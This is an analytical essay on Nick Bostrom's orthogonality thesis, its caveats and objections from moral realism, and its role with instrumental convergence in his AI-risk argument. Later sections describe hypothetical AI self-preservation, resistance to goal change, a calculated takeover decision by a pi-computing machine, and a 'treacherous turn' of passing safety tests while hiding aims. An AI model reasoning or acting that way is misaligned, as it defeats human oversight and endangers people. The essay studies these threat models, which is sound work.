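# Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis in "The Superintelligent Will" and Superintelligence

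## What Bostrom's thesis says

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. A machine far more intelligent than any human could therefore have no goal except making paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave the thesis its standard form in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), published in the journal *Minds and Machines*. He restated it in chapter 7 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), also called "The Superintelligent Will." Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

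An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve a final one. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips will also seek wire, but will stop seeking it once it learns of a better material. The thesis concerns only final goals. Bostrom thinks that very different agents will tend to share some instrumental ones. He is casual about defining "final go

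" goals. The article's abstract glosses them as "purposes", and the philosopher John Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, could find no definition in the book. Danaher defines them as the goals an agent "fundamentally and necessarily" aims at. "Necessarily" seems too strong, since Bostrom describes agents that deliberately rewrite their own final goals, for instance so that others can trust their promises.

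### Two forerunners

Bostrom's paperclip example predates the orthogonality thesis. It appears in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), which lists ways a superintelligence would differ from other technologies, including that artificial intellects "need not have humanlike motives". Bostrom first gave a benign example. Humans are rarely willing slaves, he observed, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal, with no wish to revolt. He then described a superintelligence whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible and which resists every attempt to alter that goal. On the 2003 account, the designers determine which kind is created, because they specify its original motivations. Bostrom held this view even though he allowed that a superintelligence might surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking. He did not yet make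 a general claim about levels of intelligence.

"The Superintelligent Will" (2012) opens by warning against attributing human motives to machines. Bostrom takes his illustration from an essay in *Global Catastrophic Risks* by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on the dangers of AI. Covers of pulp science fiction magazines used to show bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artist apparently assumed that attractiveness was a property of the woman herself and didn't consider what a giant insect would find attractive. Bostrom adds that an artificial mind could be even less like us than an alien. The alien would have evolved, so it would not be surprising if it cared about food, injury or offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. It might want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to calculate decimals of pi forever.

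Human intuitions about minds come from a small and uniform sample, so the fact that a goal strikes humans as pointless is poor evidence that no intelligent mind could have it. This removes a reason to doubt the thesis, but it does not show that intelligent minds could have more or less any goal.

### The wording in the article and in the book

In 2012, Bostrom stated the thesis in two sentences. He first wrote, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He then wrote more plainly that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more ..."

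In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom keeps the second sentence of his 2012 statement word for word but shortens the first to say only that intelligence and final goals "are orthogonal". The statement no longer mentions axes or possible agents that vary freely, though the preceding paragraph still mentions the axes. Danaher correctly quotes this shorter version, which appears on page 107 of the first edition. Müller and Cannon's *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) quotes the 2012 sentences and gives page references to both works, but the first sentence is not on page 107. The chapter's opening page has a looser formulation, which calls intelligence and final goals "independent variables" and says any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. It omits "more or less" and is qualified only by a parenthesis about caveats. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), a paper on the goals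 of autonomous AI, quotes this version, so its readers see a stronger claim than the one Bostrom makes two pages later.

The book omits the phrase "can freely vary", which Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) find ambiguous in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. On a strong reading, more or less any pairing of intelligence and final goal is workable in any given environment. On a weak reading, each pairing is workable in at least one environment. They imagine a paperclip maximiser that is still too weak to defy its programmers. It would like to promise them good treatment, but they would see that it had no reason to keep the promise later. So it rewrites its final goals to give the programmers' wishes real weight, because it expects to make more paperclips that way than if they switched it off. A clever paperclip maximiser may therefore stop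 being one when it is surrounded by watchful and powerful agents. Miller and colleagues count this against the strong reading only. The book's wording gives that reading little support, and Bostrom had already explained in a 2012 footnote that he meant the combinations to be logically possible.

The phrase "more or less" occurs twice in the thesis, once for levels of intelligence and once for goals, so the thesis allows exceptions for both. Miller and colleagues take the phrase as a sign that Bostrom is describing what one should typically expect to be possible. Müller and Cannon assume that the exceptions are paradoxical goals, such as the goal of becoming less intelligent, and that Bostrom did not mean to exclude goals on ethical grounds. Bostrom does not say how many exceptions would make the thesis false.

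The words "in principle" mean that the thesis doesn't depend on how hard it would be to build a particular agent. Bostrom notes that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be very hard, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence. "Possible agents" are agents that could exist, whether or not anybody ever builds them. The thesis is therefore that for nearly every combination of an intelligence level and a final goal, an agent with both could exist. It doesn't imply anything about how common each combination is.

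Critics sometimes omit these words. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) treats the thesis as an assumption of "absolute separation" between intelligence and values, and replies that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. That may well be true of organisms, but Bostrom never claimed an absolute separation, and a fact about evolved minds does not show which other minds are possible.

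### Intelligence as skill with means

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "something like skill at prediction, planning, and means–ends reasoning in general". An agent with this skill foresees what its actions would lead to and finds the ones that best serve its goal, but the skill does not supply the goal. Müller and Cannon give the example of chess computers, which range from feeble to superhuman but all aim at checkmate. The goal can vary too. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score that a chess program gives to each position, much the same machinery will search for ways to lose.

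Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it in a sense that includes having sensible ends. Danaher gives the example of a person whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. Philosophers may call this person irrational, while economists do not assess motives and would find nothing wrong as long as the counting is consistent and efficient. Bostrom sides roughly with the economists, and adds that the agent must also be good at getting what it wants. In 2012 he still used "instrumental rationality" as a synonym for intelligence, but he dropped it from the definition in *Superintelligence*. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), a longer defence of the thesis, Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong writes that even "intelligence" has too many connotations and that he would prefer "efficiency".

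Bostrom uses this narrow sense of "intelligence" because he wants to know what a powerful machine would do to the world, and for that purpose its skill at reaching its goals matters more than whether the goals deserve respect. This choice makes the thesis easier to defend. Anyone who thinks that real intelligence includes wisdom about goals will reply that Bostrom has changed the subject, and in a sense he has, though he does so openly. The thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, but Bostrom denies that it depends on that view.

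Bostrom takes his test case from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a hedonist who cares equally about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a future Tuesday, which he ignores. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone.

Suppose that on Monday he must choose between an operation on Tuesday without anaesthetic, at 100 units of pain, and the same operation on Wednesday with anaesthetic, at 1 unit. He gives Tuesday's pain no weight now, so he compares 0 with 1 and books Tuesday. If he is clever, he will foresee that on Tuesday morning he will compare 100 with 1 and want to cancel. So on Monday he also pays a nonrefundable fee and asks a friend to lock the clinic door behind him. His predictions are accurate, and each step serves what he wants on Monday.

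Parfit held that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that. His argument requires only that the man need not be unintelligent, which is hard to deny given how well he plans. However, the example supports only part of the thesis, because Parfit's hedonist is an otherwise normal human being with a single gap in his concerns. The example shows that flawless planning can coexist with one very strange preference, but not that it can exist in a mind whose preferences are all strange.

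### The caveats

Bostrom attaches three qualifications to the thesis, which he calls "weak constraints" in the 2012 article. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), a blog post comparing the two texts, notes that the book drops the word "weak". The post also objects that the constraints rule out indefinitely large regions of the space of goals, and so defeat the thesis's basic point rather than merely blurring it.

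Complex goals need memory. A floor of one million tiles, each black or white, has 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, and making the floor match any one of them is a possible goal. A machine with 1,000 bytes of memory, or 8,000 bits, can be in at most 2^8,000 different states, so it cannot hold a different goal for each pattern. It can store a chessboard pattern, because a short rule generates it, but nearly all the others are too complex to fit. The machine could instead store the instruction "copy the plan on the wall", but then its final goal is to follow whatever plan hangs there, and anyone who swaps the plan changes what the machine does.

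Adding memory does not remove the limit, because there is always a larger floor. Any finite memory can hold only finitely many of the infinitely many possible goals. If "more or less any final goal" means most goals by count, then the blog post is right and the statement is false. Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false "taken literally", because a goal whose description fills five planets' worth of material, or which takes twenty years to check, would cripple any agent that had it. He therefore restricts the claim to goals of feasible complexity. This barely affects Bostrom's examples, because "calculate pi" and "make paperclips" are short. The restriction also concerns memory more than planning skill, since an unintelligent machine with a vast memory could store the floor pattern.

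Armstrong also limits the claim to highly intelligent agents, because one can always make an agent stupider. Given the first caveat, this reasoning seems hasty, since an agent made stupid enough may no longer be able to hold its original goal. A commenter in *Superintelligence 9*, part of an online reading group on the book, illustrated this by saying that humans can have goals that a cow cannot conceive of.

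Bostrom says that for an agent to have a goal, the goal may need to be functionally integrated with the agent's decision processes, not merely stored. A thermostat with "bring about world peace" engraved on its chip still only regulates heat. For the thermostat to have that goal, the words would have to affect which actions it chose. It would then need some way of telling which actions bring peace nearer, which requires a model of the world and so at least a modest degree of intelligence.

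The last caveat concerns minds that can modify themselves. An intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. This is compatible with the thesis, which is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist at a given moment. Armstrong reads the thesis as a claim about possible states and declines to defend free variation "in any dynamical sense". He also excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, partly because it is hard to see how an agent that wanted to be stupid would have become intelligent in the first place.

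Other writers treat the thesis as a claim about how goals change. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes an AI's final goal as moving through the space of possible goals, and takes the thesis to suggest that most points in that space could be where the goal stops changing. This claim is stronger than Bostrom's, because a superintelligence could have a goal at one time even if every superintelligence would eventually abandon it. Bostrom argues separately that agents will mostly keep their final goals, because an agent that changes its goal makes its present goal less likely to be achieved.

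### Why the graph is only an image

Orthogonal lines meet at right angles, and Bostrom asks his readers to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis, motivation on the other and a possible agent at every point. Müller and Cannon find the picture useful but doubt that either quantity has just one dimension. Intelligence comes closer, although an agent may plan very well in one domain and badly in another. Goals have no natural order, so there is no fact about whether making paperclips lies between counting sand and calculating pi. Reordering the goals along the axis would not affect whether the thesis is true. Right angles, distances and slopes on such a graph therefore mean nothing beyond the claim that the pairs are possible. Jessica Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, calls orthogonality a bad metaphor.

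Goals can be ordered for a particular purpose. For example, if we plot the length of each goal's shortest description against an agent's memory, the first caveat appears as a rising boundary. No agents lie above it, because their goals would be too complex to fit in their memory.

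## The case for the thesis and the objection from moral knowledge

### A search that can serve any goal

Bostrom's positive argument for the thesis is a single sentence in the 2012 article. He writes that intelligent search for the best plans "can be performed in the service of any goal". The chess program that can be switched to trying to lose is a small example, since its goal changes but it keeps its skill.

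Danaher thought this rather thin. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), he observed that Bostrom doesn't formally defend the thesis but answers objections to it, presumably hoping that it will look more plausible if it survives them. The chess example also leaves an obvious gap, because a chess program cannot ask whether its goal is worth pursuing. A superintelligence could, and a critic will say that its goals would then stop being arbitrary. Armstrong and Yudkowsky both offer fuller arguments for the thesis.

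### Armstrong's argument from ideal agents to real ones

Armstrong starts with theoretical agents. His main example is AIXI, a mathematically defined agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, favours the simpler ones, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. If the reward rises whenever some measurable goal comes closer, AIXI will pursue that goal about as well as any agent could, and the same definition works for any reward we choose.

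Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculations. So Armstrong imagines giving a similar super-agent the job of designing a machine that could run in our world and would pursue some goal G. If the super-agent can succeed, an intelligent real-world agent with goal G is possible, even though the super-agent itself is not. Anyone who denies that such an agent is possible must say that the super-agent would fail, and that a human society would also fail even if it badly wanted to build the machine and had a million years to do it. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinary. But he admits that most of them follow from the claim that no efficient agent with goal G can exist, so a critic who has a reason to believe that claim will accept the others too.

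AIXI shows only that unlimited skill can serve any reward signal, which is a narrower claim than Bostrom's. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia-style article that sets out Yudkowsky's case, points out that a computable version of AIXI can have goals only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to adapt the design to have a goal about the outside world, such as creating diamonds.

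Armstrong next asks what people could build, assuming they can build human-level AI. Some designs store the goal separately as a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and a programmer could replace that function. Neural networks have no such separate part, so for designs like these Armstrong relies on the variety of human goals. If anyone has ever had a certain goal, however strange, a digital copy of that person's mind would have it too.

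Armstrong extends the range with a thought experiment about coercion. A man with a gun to his head will file papers or walk dogs as cleverly as he does anything else, although he only wants not to be shot. Armstrong suggests putting the gunman and the victim inside one machine. A simple component measures progress towards the goal and punishes an intelligent component whose own goal is to survive. The machine as a whole then works for the imposed goal, but I would hesitate to call it a final goal, since the intelligent component would presumably disable the simple one if it could. Armstrong replies that an intelligent component at all like a human would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own.

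Armstrong regards superintelligence as the hardest case, because the process that produces one might not be able to reach every goal. His best argument involves an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. We could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the action that best served G. Together they would form a superintelligent agent with goal G. So if the thesis is false, he says, nobody can build an oracle.

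This argument works well against the view that prediction itself depends on having the right goals, but less well against the view that great intelligence brings moral motives with it. The oracle is superintelligent too, so on the second view it might refuse to help plan a massacre. Armstrong deliberately leaves moral realism aside because no experiment can currently settle it. He doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for agents that people could build, and defends only the weaker claim that high intelligence puts very little constraint on their final goals.

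### Yudkowsky's argument from payment

Suppose aliens credibly offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. We would ask how many paperclips a given plan would produce and look for plans that produced more. We would also remember to eat, and do scientific research if it helped. Arbital argues that an agent could answer the same questions without payment, simply because it wanted paperclips.

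The article distinguishes two versions of the thesis. In the weak version, some possible agent pursues the given goal. In the strong version, that agent also need not be twisted or defective, and it faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. The strong version would be false if, for example, a machine could keep wanting paperclips only because a mental blind spot hid how pointless they were. A superintelligence making paperclips for pay would need no blind spot, so it might be cleverer. On either version, some goals are impossible, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, and no payment would help us achieve them.

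The comparison with paid work counters the common suspicion that a mind with a silly goal must be bad at thinking, but it is less helpful on whether such a mind would keep its goal once it understood morality. If the aliens paid for paperclips made out of people, many of us would refuse, for reasons unrelated to any difficulty in planning the work. If moral knowledge motivates every intelligent agent, it would motivate both the paid worker and the volunteer.

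A critic might also say that wanting only paperclips is like believing that 2 + 2 = 5. Such a mind may be possible, but we would expect it to be a poor one. Arbital concedes that the number of possible minds does little to answer this objection. It replies that believing the false sum would hinder science and engineering, while wanting only paperclips would not. I think this is right about engineering, but whether it is right about ethics depends on whether there are moral facts and how learning them would affect an agent.

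### The objection at full strength

Bostrom's first caveat is that very simple minds cannot have very complex goals. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, Danaher asks whether high intelligence might also rule out some goals, as low intelligence does. He calls the main argument for this possibility the motivating belief objection. Its premises are that more intelligent agents have more accurate beliefs, including moral ones, and that accurate moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them and forbid some goals. Its conclusion is that the more intelligent an agent is, the less likely it is to have a forbidden goal.

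The mathematician Olle Häggström included moral realism among the possible weak points of Bostrom's theory, as Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, explains. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), sets out Häggström's argument with three premises:

- Moral realism: there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks.
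- The denial of moral scepticism: agents can come to know these facts.
- Moral internalism: whoever sincerely judges an act to be morally required is thereby motivated to do it. (Some versions say only that the person has a reason to do it, which would be less help, since a machine could ignore the reason.)

Suppose a superintelligent machine is about to melt down a hospital for the steel. If the wrongness of the plan is a knowable fact, the machine should be able to work it out, just as it worked out the steel's melting point. Once it sincerely judges that it ought to leave the hospital alone, it has a motive to do so. On this view, nobody has to program the machine to be good, because its intelligence is enough to make it good.

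In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström doubts that all this is true and calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". But he accepts that, if true, it would defeat most of his own case that a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal. He had argued that a machine which dropped paperclips for something worthier could never have had paperclips as its final goal. He admits that this argument is a little circular, since it assumes that stable final goals of that kind are possible.

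The premises have substantial support among metaethicists, the specialists in the nature of morality. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 65.35% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Moral internalism had 41.18% support, slightly less than the 44.80% for externalism, the view that a person can sincerely make a moral judgement without being motivated to act on it.

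These percentages come from separate questions, so they do not show what share of respondents hold both realism and internalism. If the same people answered both questions, that share could be anywhere from 6.53% (65.35 + 41.18 − 100) to 41.18% (if every internalist is a realist). It would be about 27% if the two views were unrelated. Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to be externalists, which would put the share below 27%. The survey had no question about moral scepticism.

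Many internalists also hold a view too weak to support the objection. They say that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Others accept that stronger motives can override the moral one.

Informal evidence about humans is mixed. In a summary of his article, Dung reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Armstrong names scientists who did terrible things or held terrible views, including the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller. A few examples can't establish how intelligence and morality are related in people, let alone in machines, but Lenard and Teichmüller show that great scientific ability does not guarantee decency.

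### How Hume would block it

According to the Humean theory of motivation, an agent needs a desire as well as a belief in order to act. Someone who believes it is sunny will not go outside because of that belief unless they also want something, such as some sun. In the same way, a machine could believe that melting down a hospital is wrong and do it anyway, because it has no desire to avoid doing wrong. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could learn every moral fact without acquiring any new final goals.

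A Humean can still be an internalist, but only by denying that a moral judgement is just a belief. The judgement might be partly a desire, for example. Learning more facts would then not be enough to produce it, and the objection fails at an earlier step.

Philosophers disagree about the Humean theory, and Bostrom cites recent defences of it without adding his own. He sensibly does not rest the thesis on it, since the thesis would then be only as secure as a disputed theory of human psychology. Even if the theory is true, it only removes an objection and does not show that an agent could have more or less any desire to begin with.

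### Bostrom's replies without Hume

Bostrom suggests that even if moral beliefs might motivate an agent, it could have standing desires strong enough to override them. Danaher doubts this in both of his posts. He expects moral beliefs, if they motivate at all, to do so very strongly, because a moral belief gives a decisive reason to act. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* he predicts that a staunch moral realist will say the moral belief would overwhelm the supposed final goal.

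I don't find this persuasive. A reason can settle what someone should do without having much effect on what they do, as when someone breaks a promise and feels bad about it. A critic may answer that a superintelligence would not share this human weakness. But acting against one's moral judgement need not involve any mistake about means and ends, which is all Bostrom means by a lack of intelligence.

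The reply has a drawback, because if moral beliefs always motivate, no agent that has them can have paperclips as its only final goal. Suppose a machine's desire for paperclips always outweighs its moral motive. When two plans would make equally many paperclips, the moral motive could still lead the machine to choose the one that hurt fewer people. The machine would then care about something besides paperclips, though it would be nearly as dangerous as one without the moral motive.

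Bostrom avoids this with his next suggestion, that perhaps an agent could be as intelligent as we like without ever acquiring the motivating beliefs. In 2012 Danaher objected that skill with means and ends must surely include the ability to form accurate beliefs. Two years later he was more sympathetic, and compared the suggestion to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that evolution selects for survival and so need not give creatures true beliefs. Many philosophers reject Plantinga's argument, and Danaher adds that the people building an AI would presumably want its beliefs to be true. Still, he notes that Bostrom needs to claim only that high intelligence does not guarantee true beliefs in every domain, which he calls "a harder claim to defeat".

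The comparison with Plantinga makes the suggestion sound stranger than it is. A machine that makes paperclips at our expense needs many true beliefs about steel. It also needs to know what people consider wrong, so that it can predict when they will try to stop it, but it doesn't need to know whether they are right. This seems to me the strongest reply, as long as "intelligence" keeps Bostrom's narrow meaning. It is harder to reconcile with his definition of superintelligence, since ethics is presumably one of the domains in which such an intellect would greatly exceed us. Müller and Cannon press that point.

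Bostrom also suggests that a very alien system might have nothing that works like a belief or a desire, in which case a theory about moral beliefs would not apply to it. He says this would help the thesis if such a system could be built to pursue any given final goal. Danaher rightly complained in 2012 that this does little more than restate the thesis. Such a system is also hard to picture, because a system that predicts what its actions will do must represent the world somehow, and those representations would function much like beliefs. By 2014 Danaher had "nothing to say" about the idea except that he supposed it was possible.

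Later in the article, Bostrom grants for the sake of argument that there are objective moral facts, that any fully rational agent would comprehend them, and that whoever fully comprehends them is necessarily motivated to act on them. He says the thesis could still be true if comprehending them takes some faculty that an agent could lack while its instrumental reasoning was flawless. A colour-blind physicist can measure the wavelength of red light and predict what other people will call red without ever seeing it as they do. Perhaps a machine could be in a similar position with respect to goodness.

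Bostrom does not say what this faculty would be. Danaher's complaint about the Future-Tuesday case applies here as well. He asks what makes people rational in the fuller sense, if not skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and accuses Bostrom of playing "a dubious definitional game". The accusation seems a little harsh, because Bostrom is open about his definition and only needs the two abilities to be separable. But Bostrom asserts that they are separable without showing it.

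Danaher is undecided. He has some sympathy for a version of the objection, but recognises decent arguments against both realism and internalism. Given how much could go wrong, he thinks we should proceed for now "as if" the orthogonality thesis is true. This is sound advice, since wrongly relying on a machine's conscience could be far worse than taking unnecessary precautions, but it gives us no further reason to believe the thesis.

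### What internalism rules out

Dung accepts the strong form of internalism for the sake of argument but denies that it makes a superintelligence safe. He points to amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well but don't care about it. An amoralist might be a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice and feels no inclination to follow it. Psychopaths may be real examples. Internalists usually grant that such a professor could exist, but deny that the professor sincerely judges anything to be morally required. On one account, the professor uses "ought" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call an obligation. On another, the professor isn't fully competent with moral words.

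Dung concludes that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction of what moral thinking will cause an agent to do. Similarly, the rule that all bachelors are unmarried does not stop a bachelor from marrying. It only implies that he will no longer be a bachelor once he does. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that it was not making a sincere moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting."

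The critic can fall back on the premise that a superintelligent agent must have moral knowledge. An agent that makes no sincere moral judgements presumably has no moral knowledge, so perhaps it isn't superintelligent. Dung replies that the amoralist's failure has nothing to do with intelligence, because its only defect is that its moral words lack their usual connection with motivation. Even if the critic refuses to call the machine superintelligent, it can still do everything it could do before.

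Dung's reply does not address a bolder view, on which any mind that understands what is right is moved to do it. Arbital calls this "universalist moral internalism" and says that it directly contradicts the orthogonality thesis but is not what most modern philosophers mean by internalism. Someone who holds this view could say that a paperclip maximiser does not truly understand what is right. But the machine might still predict very accurately everything that humans will say and think about right and wrong. If its lack of understanding never makes it worse at predicting or planning, it is no less dangerous to the people in its way. Dung argues that to defeat the thesis, a critic would have to show that an agent cannot have or learn certain problem-solving abilities without also having particular final goals.

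## How the thesis supports the book's argument that AI is dangerous

### Why Bostrom adds a second thesis

If the orthogonality thesis is true, we cannot assume that a very intelligent machine will be benevolent. Someone could accept this and still not worry about AI, because the thesis also allows for a superintelligence that wants only to calculate pi, which sounds harmless. Bostrom therefore pairs it with the instrumental convergence thesis, which implies that even a machine with a harmless-sounding goal might cause harm.

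The underlying idea comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom credits him but dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that the machine feels and might resist. He points out that hardly anyone has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet people do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of most other things they want.

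The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals serve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom introduces it more boldly in both the article and the book, where he writes of goals that "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to pursue. He discusses five:

- Self-preservation: an agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists then.
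- Goal-content integrity: an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it keeps them, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning and more information tend to improve an agent's decisions, whatever it is trying to do.
- Technological perfection: with more efficient technology, an agent gets more of what it wants from the same inputs.
- Resource acquisition: matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project.

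All five instrumental goals have exceptions. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, as long as another copy has the same goal. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for its own intelligence. Intelligence can also stop being useful once an agent has done what it needed it for. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and then digests part of its own brain. An agent may even simplify its final goals if storing part of them takes a lot of resources and that part will almost never affect what it does.

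Resource acquisition matters most for the argument about catastrophe, and Bostrom thinks even modest goals can lead a machine to acquire resources. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. Each check adds less expected value than the last, but if checking has no downside and the machine has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. This example assumes the machine always takes the action with the highest expected value. A machine that only needed to be 99% sure would stop after a check or two.

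### The machine that wants decimals of pi

If the orthogonality thesis is true, we can infer very little about a machine's final goals from its intelligence. Bostrom describes three other ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. If its designers can give it the goal they choose, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. If they make it by copying a person's brain in detail, it may inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancements could corrupt them. Even if we know almost nothing about its final goals, we can still expect it to pursue convergent instrumental goals. This last method works better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them. We can use it to predict what they will seek, but not how.

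Bostrom applies this method to a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate more digits of pi. Suppose it runs in a data centre that people supply with electricity, and it expects to calculate 10^15 more digits if it keeps cooperating with them. If it took over the world's resources, it could calculate 10^18. If it tried and failed, people would switch it off and it would calculate no more.

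A takeover attempt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success is worth 10^18 ÷ 10^4 = 10^14 expected digits. This is less than the 10^15 digits the machine expects from cooperating, so it cooperates. When the chance of success rises to 1 in 100, an attempt is worth 10^16 expected digits, so the machine attempts a takeover. With these figures, the switch comes at 1 in 1,000. A patient machine might wait longer if it expected its chances to keep improving.

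The machine's goal of calculating digits of pi stays the same throughout, and it never bears anyone ill will. It is dangerous to people because they use resources it could use to calculate more digits, and because they might switch it off. Bostrom accepts that we might be able to arrange things so that the machine can calculate the most digits by promoting human welfare, but it would then behave well only while that arrangement lasted.

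In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this sudden change of behaviour a "treacherous turn" and uses it to argue against relying on safety tests. Suppose engineers confine an AI and plan to release it only if it behaves well. A benevolent superintelligence would try to pass the test so that it could help people, and the pi machine would try to pass so that it could get more computers. If both understand the test and can behave as it requires, the result doesn't help the engineers tell them apart. A less capable AI may not understand the test or may fail to hide its aims, so testing can still be informative at earlier stages.

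The calculation also assumes that the machine values the last digit as much as the first and will accept any gamble with a high enough average return. Few people would stake everything they own on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it. Bostrom says that AIs need not be this cautious. That is fair, but an AI could also be cautious, and it would then need a much better chance of success before turning on anyone.

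### How chapter 8 combines the premises

An AI that wants the world's resources also needs the power to take them, so in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* Bostrom combines the two theses with a claim about power. He argues that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead in power to dominate the world. It could then form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

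He thinks this could happen even in a fairly close race. Suppose a project takes a year to get from human-level AI to a strong superintelligence, and the leading project is six months ahead. For the first nine months, people do most of the work of improving the AI. Then the AI can do most of that work itself, and the rest takes only three months. The leading project has its superintelligence at month 12, while its rival won't reach the fast phase until month 15. A six-month lead could therefore be decisive if AI improvement speeds up like this.

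A superintelligence with such a lead might not use it, just as the United States did not take over the world when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949. Bostrom replies that much of what restrains human groups need not restrain an AI. Conspirators, for example, have to worry that some of them will later push out the rest, but a single unified agent does not. An AI might also lack the scruples that make some people refuse to do certain things whatever the benefits.

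It follows from the orthogonality thesis that the winner's goals need not be humane. Bostrom also says that a goal like calculating pi is easier to build into a machine than a humane one. He called it "probably technically easier" in the 2012 article and "technically a lot easier" in the book. He infers that, without a special effort, the first superintelligence may well have some such goal. The orthogonality thesis doesn't support this step, since it is only about what is possible.

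Finally, instrumental convergence gives a superintelligence with almost any such goal a reason to gather resources without limit and to remove threats. Human bodies contain useful atoms, and people need food, land and energy that the machine could use for something else. Bostrom concludes that humanity could easily become extinct. He calls existential catastrophe a "plausible default outcome" of creating superintelligence, and admits that parts of the reasoning remain unresolved.

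The philosopher Gregor Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, lays out the argument in much the same way, but adds that it also requires a serious possibility that someone will build a superintelligence. Betz words the convergence premise more strongly than Bostrom does, as a claim about all superintelligent systems, whatever their final goals.

Without a decisive strategic advantage, the pi machine would still want our resources but might be unable to take them. It might have to trade with people or with rival AIs. This would defeat Bostrom's argument as he states it, but some of the danger would remain. An AI could destroy civilisation and itself in a failed bid for power. Dung also notes that an AI that isn't superintelligent might overpower humanity by being better than us in a few strategically important domains.

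Without the orthogonality thesis, someone could hope that any mind able to take over the world would also care about the people in it. Such a mind would still gather resources, but it might use them to help us. However, Bostrom doesn't need the whole thesis to argue that a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily care about us. Dung points out that the thesis may be stronger than the claim that a superintelligence could have bad goals. If high intelligence ruled out nine goals in ten but not maximising paperclips, the orthogonality thesis would be false, but a paperclip maximiser would be just as dangerous.

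Without instrumental convergence, the pi machine might go on calculating with the computers it already has and leave everyone alone. We would then have to fear only machines whose final goals involved harming people or taking what people need, and it would be much easier to avoid building one by accident.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon argue that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two different senses. They reduce the case to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think each premise is true if interpreted charitably. But they argue that to escape our control, a machine would need general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater and includes the ability to reflect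 on goals. The orthogonality thesis, they say, holds only for instrumental intelligence, which finds means to a given goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

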